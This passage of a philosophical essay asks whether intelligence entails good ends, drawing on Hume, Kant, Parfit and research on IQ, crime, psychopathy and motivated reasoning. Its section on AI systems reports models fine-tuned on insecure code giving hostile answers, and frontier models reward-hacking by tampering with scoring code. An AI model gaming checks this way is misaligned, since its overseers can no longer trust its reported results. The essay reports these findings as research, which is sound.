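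The poisoner may agree that murder is wrong and not care. Müller and Cannon cite Immanuel Kant's view that greater rationality brings both better insight into morality and a stronger motive to act on it. A philosopher who agreed with Kant might say that the poisoner knows only that people call murder wrong, much as a colour-blind man knows that people call tomatoes red. Hume would say that the poisoner may know that murder is wrong, but that a belief can't move him to act unless he also has a desire.

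Everyday experience doesn't settle the matter. Someone who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong usually feels at least some reluctance to eat it, which fits Kant's view. Hume can reply that she already wanted to avoid doing wrong. If she keeps eating meat for the rest of her life, her conviction, however sincere, wasn't enough to change her behavior.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic about machines. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, people and AI have a decent chance of coming to share the same values. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the objectively right values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But the paper also points out that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. An agent could therefore know a moral law and still break it, so it needs more than knowledge to follow the law.

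Even an agent that always acted on moral truths might do us great harm. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that the true morality might be to create as much pleasure as possible. If so, a superintelligent machine would have strong reasons to turn everything, including our brains, into matter that feels more pleasure. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

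Bostrom thinks his thesis could survive even if moral truths moved everyone who fully understood them, because an agent might be faultless at finding means to its goals and still lack some faculty needed to understand morality fully. But this defence makes the definition less attractive. If the poisoner can't grasp a truth that other people grasp, he lacks a kind of understanding, and people ordinarily count understanding as part of intelligence. A philosopher who believes both that there are moral truths and that knowing them moves people to act has a good reason to reject a purely instrumental definition. Anyone who doubts either claim can accept that the poisoner has understood everything.

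*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes counting the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence, and describes hypothetical machines that can disagree with people about final goals. This would widen the definition without requiring good ends, since a person may judge correctly that a goal is worthless and pursue it anyway. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls this ability wisdom instead, and limits intelligence to optimising within an accepted goal. It argues partly that the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom, but this won't persuade anyone who already doubts the thesis. It also notes that wisdom is currently harder to measure than intelligence, which is a better reason to keep two words, because a definition that covered both would be harder to apply.

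The truth may also lie between Bostrom's thesis and the tall order. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with picturing an agent's final goal as a point that moves as the agent reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere on Bostrom's view, but in only one place on the tall order. Perhaps there are several resting places, and selfishness is one of them while counting sand isn't, in which case a person could reflect as well as anyone and still be a poisoner.

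### Future Tuesdays

Parfit imagined a man with a strange goal that harms only himself. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that when Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would and will regret his choice.

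By Hume's standards, nothing is wrong with him. He has no false beliefs, because he knows that pain hurts as much on a Tuesday as on any other day. His means are good too, since he can get the date he wants by calling the hospital. But many people would call him crazy, and if they are right, an end can be irrational without any error about means or facts.

A follower of Hume might look for an error in the man's planning. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's point that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves in effect work against each other. On Monday he arranges the agony, and on Tuesday he desperately wants to escape it. If he keeps booking the operation and then cancelling it, he defeats his own aims, just as the fishing community did. But if the hospital doesn't allow cancellations, his plan works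 exactly as he intended and still seems crazy.

Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, considers the subtler defence that no desire is irrational in itself but some combinations are. Parfit gives the example of preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A woman with these preferences who owned Z might pay £1 to exchange it for Y, another £1 to exchange Y for X, and a third to get Z back, so she would have spent £3 to end up where she began. Even under a definition that leaves ends out, we can fault preferences like these, because they make it impossible for her to get what she wants.

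The Tuesday man's preferences aren't circular like this, but they do treat similar pains differently for no good reason. He could make them consistent by no longer caring about future agony on any day. Chappell points out that this would make things worse, so inconsistency can't be the only problem.

In another defence, the philosopher David Sobel suggests that if a person will have a reason to get something later, he already has a reason to help bring it about. The man will have a reason to avoid the agony on Tuesday, so he has one on Monday. Chappell replies that this still gives him no reason to want to avoid it. Sobel's argument would also support a future desire for agony just as much, if he were going to have one.

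Parfit therefore has a good case that some ends are irrational in themselves. But Bostrom can accept this, because he claims only that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent. That seems right. If the man were a brilliant engineer, his colleagues would still bring him their hardest problems, though they might not trust his choices about when to undergo painful dental treatment.

The best objection to ignoring a pain because of its date is that the pain will hurt just as much when it comes. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, calls this argument a two-edged sword, because a pain also hurts just as much when it is someone else's. If the argument shows that the Tuesday man is irrational, it seems to show the same of someone who ignores other people's suffering, as the poisoner does.

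Parfit doesn't go quite that far, since he allows that there may be a further argument for treating differences between people as more important than differences in time. He also gives an example in which timing does seem to matter. A patient wakes up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or is due to have one hour of it later today. Most of us would much rather have the ten hours behind us, and don't think that preference is irrational. So besides saying that a pain hurts as much whenever it comes and whoever feels it, one has to explain why it is reasonable to care about some differences but not others, like the day of the week.

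Hume's followers can also say that people with crazy desires aren't thinking clearly. Parfit imagines someone with a doomsday machine who knows all the facts and would still destroy the world to save his finger from a scratch. If he isn't thinking clearly by definition, Parfit says, the definition already assumes that some desires are irrational. If the claim that clear thinkers never have such desires is a factual one, it is hard to predict whether it would hold. Similarly, anyone who insists that no truly intelligent person would kill for money must either make that true by definition or look at what intelligent people do.

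## What is known about intelligence and harmful conduct

Researchers have studied how intelligent people behave mostly by comparing test scores with criminal records. On average, people with higher scores get into less trouble with the law for ordinary crimes, which runs against Sternberg's worry that people with high scores endanger the species. It is much less clear that people with higher scores have better goals.

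### Test scores and convictions

In the largest study of this kind, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, 2012) linked the scores of 700,514 Swedish men on the army's ability test to court records. Military service was compulsory, so nearly every man took the test at about eighteen. The researchers counted a man as an offender if a court convicted him of a violent offence between 1973 and 2009. Violent offences included assault, robbery, threats, arson and homicide, but not sexual crimes.

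The test had a nine-point scale with an average of 5. Among the brothers in the sample, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 and men with one averaged 3.8. Among full brothers, the gap was 0.72 standard deviations, or about 11 points on the usual IQ scale. That gap is large, but the two groups overlap considerably. If we picked one man at random from each, the convicted man would have the higher score about three times in ten.

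If a man of average ability has a 5.5 per cent chance of a violent conviction, the study's statistical model implies a chance of about 2.4 per cent for a man one standard deviation above average in ability and about 11 per cent for a man one standard deviation below.

Allowing for family income, single mothers and the size of the town made almost no difference to this link, even though poor children tend to do worse on tests and have more trouble with the police. But when Frisell and colleagues compared 119,195 pairs of full brothers, who share a home and parents, the link shrank by nearly half. In the example, the chances become about 3.6 and 8 per cent. Errors in the test scores explain some of the shrinkage, because they matter more when the two people compared are similar, but they don't explain all of it. Something that brothers share must therefore explain part of the original link,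 perhaps the way their parents treated them.

Even the remaining link may not be an effect of intelligence. One brother may be more impulsive than the other, and impulsiveness could cause both fights and poor test results. Some researchers also suspect that young men who are likely to get into trouble don't try very hard on the test, which is a version of Colvin's old complaint that intelligence tests are partly tests of character.

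The IQ gap also varies between kinds of offender. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* describes early work in which delinquents scored 8 IQ points below other young people. Those who had been in trouble steadily since childhood scored 17 points below, while those who offended only as teenagers scored 1 point below. A teenager who steals cars for two years and then stops is therefore probably about as intelligent as his classmates, even though he harmed people. Low scores seem to go with lasting trouble that starts early rather than with wrongdoing in general.

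*Psychiatric and neurological disorders in late adolescence and risk of convictions* followed Swedish conscripts for many years and found the highest risk of a violent conviction among men with an intellectual disability, a group that included men with IQs of 70 to 85. In Sweden, conviction rates fell with each step up in ability, even above the average.

### Offenders nobody catches

The poisoner would appear in the Swedish data among the men with no violent conviction, and his high score would raise that group's average.

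A few people like him would make no difference to such a large study, but its results would be biased if abler offenders generally escaped conviction more often. Suppose that 10 per cent of men at every level of ability commit a violent crime, and that courts convict 60 per cent of the less able offenders but only 30 per cent of the more able. The conviction rates will be 6 and 3 per cent, so the less able men will look twice as violent even though they are no more violent. Frisell and colleagues think this kind of bias probably accounts for part of their result. Less able offenders may be easier to identify, worse at lying and less successful under interrogation and in court.

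Convictions miss many offences. *Childhood Predictors and Adult Life Success of Adolescent Delinquency Abstainers* compared boys' court records up to the age of eighteen with what they admitted to researchers. Courts had convicted 117 of them, while another 239 admitted offences but had no conviction. The convicted boys reported about 38 acts each on average and the others about 8, so the boys without a conviction committed about three in ten of all the acts admitted.

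Some researchers use self-reports instead of court records, which miss offenders who are never caught. The psychologists Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva did so in 1988 with a group of young New Zealanders. Delinquents unknown to the police had lower IQs than young people who reported no delinquency, and about the same IQs as delinquents whom the police had caught. *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* cites a systematic review that also found a link between intelligence and delinquency in both official records and self-reports. Differences in who gets caught therefore can't fully explain the link, at least among the young. But someone clever enough to mislead a detective may also mislead a researcher, and neither kind of study has a good way to identify such people.

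*Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* found that young offenders with higher estimated IQs were less likely to be arrested again for a serious crime. The paper suggests that intelligence may protect people either from making risky decisions or from being caught. It supports the second explanation with earlier findings that higher IQ was associated with more crime overall.

Even if more intelligent people do commit fewer crimes, their goals might be no better than anyone else's. Suppose a surgeon and an unemployed man with little foresight are both tempted to rob a jeweller. The surgeon has a large income to lose and can foresee how the police would trace her, while the man has less to lose and expects to get away with it. If he commits the robbery and she doesn't, the difference in their behaviour may come entirely from what they expect to happen. She has chosen a better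 way to secure a comfortable life, and may not have considered the jeweller's interests.

Crime is also a poor measure of harm. A lobbyist who legally delays a ban on a poisonous paint additive may injure more children than any robber does. Doing harm on that scale takes ability, education and usually an influential position, so a study of convictions leaves out the kind of harm for which intelligence is most useful.

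### Psychopathy

Psychopaths, as psychologists use the term, are callous, manipulative and often impulsive, and feel little guilt. They are the closest match to the poisoner in the research. Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist who set out the first formal criteria for psychopathy, thought psychopaths were "usually more clever than the average person". *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* reports that later research hasn't supported his view, and that the link between psychopathy and intelligence is generally weak.

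In a 2013 meta-analysis, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues tested the idea of the "evil genius" and found no consistent relation between intelligence and three unpleasant traits, including psychopathy. A 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy as a whole. This means that differences on one measure account for about half of one per cent of the differences on the other, so a person's IQ is almost no help in predicting whether he is a psychopath.

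The total combines parts of psychopathy that relate to intelligence in opposite directions. In the 2019 analysis, charm, lying and manipulation went with slightly higher intelligence, while shallow feeling and lack of remorse went with slightly lower intelligence. Cleckley may have generalised from talkative patients who impressed him. Small studies can't settle such details. In *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, for instance, offenders' scores on Raven's matrices correlated between 0.12 and 0.19 with three aspects of psychopathy, but correlations of that size could easily arise by chance in a sample of only sixty people.

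These results count against the popular beliefs that intelligence makes people ruthless and that it does much to stop them from becoming so. If intelligence included concern for others, people who lack that concern should do clearly worse on measures of intelligence. A defender of such a definition can correctly reply that the tests don't measure this concern, but then she can't use test results to support her definition.

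### The Nuremberg defendants

In 1945, two American officers gave psychological tests to the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany as they awaited trial at Nuremberg. Eric Zillmer, a neuropsychologist who later collected the records, gives the average IQ of the twenty-one defendants as 128 in the interview *Bats and Dancing Bears* (Najafi and Zillmer). About 97 per cent of people score lower. Hermann Göring, the most senior defendant, scored 138 and was delighted until he learned that two others had scored higher. He then called the test unreliable.

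The website Famous Trials lists the Nuremberg defendants' individual IQ scores, which average 128. The highest was 143, for the banker Hjalmar Schacht, and the lowest was 106, for Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper. The tribunal acquitted Schacht and two others, so his score is not evidence about war criminals. The eighteen men it convicted averaged about 127. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ruled the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported and killed most of its Jews, scored 141.

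A few of the scores could well be too high, because the testing conditions were far from ideal. Gustave Gilbert, one of the two testers, had trained in social psychology and, according to The Paris Review's *The Nazi Mind*, had little experience of diagnostic testing. Dimsdale (2013), in *Anatomy of Malice*, says the testers had ambitions of their own and several jobs at once, including advising the prosecution and keeping up the prisoners' morale. The defendants were bored, competed with one another and asked to try again when they got something wrong.

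More important, these twenty-one men had risen to the top of a modern state, and three had doctorates. Ministers and generals in most countries would probably do well on such a test, so the scores give no reason to think that intelligence makes people more likely to commit atrocities. The scores also don't cover the many thousands who carried out the killing.

The sample needn't be representative to test a definition, however. Anyone who claims that no highly intelligent person devotes himself to monstrous ends has to explain Seyss-Inquart, even if most intelligent people are harmless. One possible explanation is that such men were mad, but Douglas Kelley, the prison psychiatrist, examined the defendants for five months and judged them "essentially sane", though he thought some of them abnormal. Gilbert disagreed with him about how disturbed they were, but nobody has suggested that Seyss-Inquart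 couldn't follow an argument.

### Clever people who think badly

The Canadian psychologist Keith Stanovich has another explanation of why able people sometimes do foolish and damaging things. In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), he separates intelligence from rationality. He uses "intelligence" to mean the mental ability that intelligence tests measure. Rationality means having beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. It depends partly on habits that the tests barely measure, such as collecting evidence before making up one's mind or noticing that a first answer needs checking.

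One puzzle shows the difference between having the ability to solve a problem and using it. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes in either case. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Almost any adult can follow this reasoning, so people who get the puzzle wrong usually have the ability to solve it but don't use it.

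Stanovich's best evidence concerns myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence and arguments for one's own view. He and Richard West asked more than 1,400 university students to judge contentious factual claims about topics such as smoking, drinking and religion. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept a claim about the dangers of smoke. The more intelligent students showed about as much of this bias as the others.

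In another of their experiments, American students read about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in another vehicle. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Students with high scores on the university entrance test were no fairer than those with low scores.

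Stanovich's separation of rational thinking from intelligence is less sharp than these studies suggest. When he and his colleagues later built a long test of rational thinking, total scores correlated at about 0.7 with measures of intelligence, as high as the correlation between some intelligence tests. Able people learn many of the skills involved, such as reasoning about probabilities, more easily. Myside bias is an exception, and it matters here because people who do great harm often believe that the evidence is on their side.

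It might explain the fishery. A skipper who owes money on a new boat has a motive to doubt that the stock is falling, and if he is clever, he can think of many other explanations for the small fish. He has plenty of intelligence in Stanovich's sense but is using it badly. Stanovich thinks smart people who act foolishly surprise us only because everyday speech includes good judgement in the meaning of "smart". If we treat judgement as a separate quality with its own name, their foolishness is no longer surprising.

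The poisoner's beliefs fitted the evidence and his actions served his goals, so by these standards he was rational as well as intelligent. Stanovich also discusses a broader kind of rationality that includes criticising one's own goals, and the poisoner might fail by that measure. But Stanovich treats this as a further question about rationality and doesn't count it against anyone's intelligence.

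### Scientific literacy and polarisation

Stanovich found that myside bias is about equally strong at every level of ability. The American legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that the problem is worse on political questions, where the most able people are the most divided.

In 2012 Kahan and his colleagues asked 1,540 American adults how serious a risk climate change was, and tested their knowledge of science and their skill with numbers. People who scored higher were very slightly less worried (the correlations were −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for skill with numbers). They should have been more worried if people doubted the risk because they didn't understand the science. The overall correlations were weak because higher scores went with more concern among people with egalitarian values and with less concern among people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. Sternberg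 relies on research of this sort when he writes that general intelligence and scientific literacy are poor predictors of people's views on climate change.

An experiment with 1,111 people tried to find the cause. Some of them saw these results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

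In Kahan's study, some people saw figures from a test of a cream. The cream did harm, because about 75 per cent of those who used it got better, compared with about 84 per cent of those who didn't. But it seemed to work, because the biggest number by far was the 223 users who got better. People who were good with numbers found the right answer more often. Others saw the same figures relabelled to show whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. They did much better when the right answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among people who were poor with numbers and 45 among those who were good with them. Kahan interpreted this to mean that numerate people check the arithmetic only when they dislike the obvious answer.

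In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff analyzed national survey data and found, as earlier research had, that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were further apart on climate change. The same was true of evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research, but there was little sign of it for genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Knowledge therefore seems to divide people only where their side has already taken a position.

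Later studies disagree about Kahan's experimental finding that numerate people are more biased. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant reported a similar result in Australia with figures about climate change, but a preregistered replication that Emil Persson and colleagues published in 2021 didn't confirm it. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American population. For now, Stanovich's view that ability does little to reduce this bias is safer than Kahan's view that ability makes it worse.

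Scrutinizing contrary evidence more closely isn't always a bias. Someone who has read twenty sound studies that reach the same conclusion is right to look hard at a twenty-first that contradicts them. Two well-informed people who disagree may have read different studies, and both may be reasoning properly from what they have read.

Kahan doesn't think the people in his surveys are stupid. One person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends if people in her town disagree with it. She therefore benefits from using her intelligence to defend what her neighbours believe, although everyone loses when a whole country does the same. She is like the fishing crew that does better by fishing hard whatever the other crews do.

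### AI systems

Researchers can change an artificial system's conduct and see what happens to its abilities, an experiment nobody could do on people. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on one narrow task, writing computer code with security flaws. The trained model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never gave such answers to them. In a follow-up the same year, Edward Turner and colleagues produced models that gave such answers up to 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of their answers remained coherent. Coherence is a low standard and doesn't show that every ability survived, but the models could still understand a question and write a sensible reply after their conduct had changed a great deal.

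METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several leading commercial models, including OpenAI's o3, had cheated on some of its tasks. Some tampered with the code that timed or scored their work, and so got high marks without solving the problem. Cheating in this way takes some skill at programming.

These cases do not show what the systems' ultimate goals are, if they have any. A model that cheats might pursue a high score as an end in itself or only as a means to something else, and its conduct would look the same. A model that writes hostile answers may be imitating hostile characters in its training text. The cases fit the orthogonality thesis, since capable behaviour occurred together with hostility or cheating, but they are evidence about conduct rather than the goals that the thesis concerns.

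### What a correlation can show

Even if future studies solved the problem of detection, counted legal harms as well as crimes, and found that intelligent people do somewhat less harm, this would not support including good conduct in the definition of intelligence. Educated people live longer on average, but a long life is not part of being educated, and dying at forty does not make a professor less educated than her colleagues.

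Even a perfect correlation between two traits wouldn't make one part of the other's definition. In a stock example from philosophy, every creature with a heart also has kidneys. "Has a heart" still doesn't mean "has kidneys", because we can describe a creature that has one without the other. Similarly, people understand the story of the poisoner at once and see no contradiction in calling him clever.

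The research also depends on keeping intelligence separate from good conduct. Frisell and colleagues could discover a link between ability and violence because the army's test included nothing about violence. If a low score had partly meant bad conduct, the finding would have been true by definition and useless. By Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, building good ends into the concept is a real drawback, since some of the laws that scientists would most like to state about intelligence concern how it affects people's conduct.

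The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy is only −0.07, so the two definitions of intelligence will disagree about a great many people. If there were a strong negative correlation, and able people almost never had harmful ends, the definitions would agree about nearly everybody and the choice between them would hardly matter in practice.

Able people who do great harm are a problem for any definition of intelligence that requires good ends. A defender of such a definition can deny that they have much ability, but then she has to explain how Seyss-Inquart scored 141 on an IQ test and ran a country. She can also accept that he was able but decline to call him intelligent, much as biologists stopped calling whales fish. She would then have to show that her change makes the concept more useful, as theirs did. Her definition would sort people by their conduct, and we already have words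 for that.
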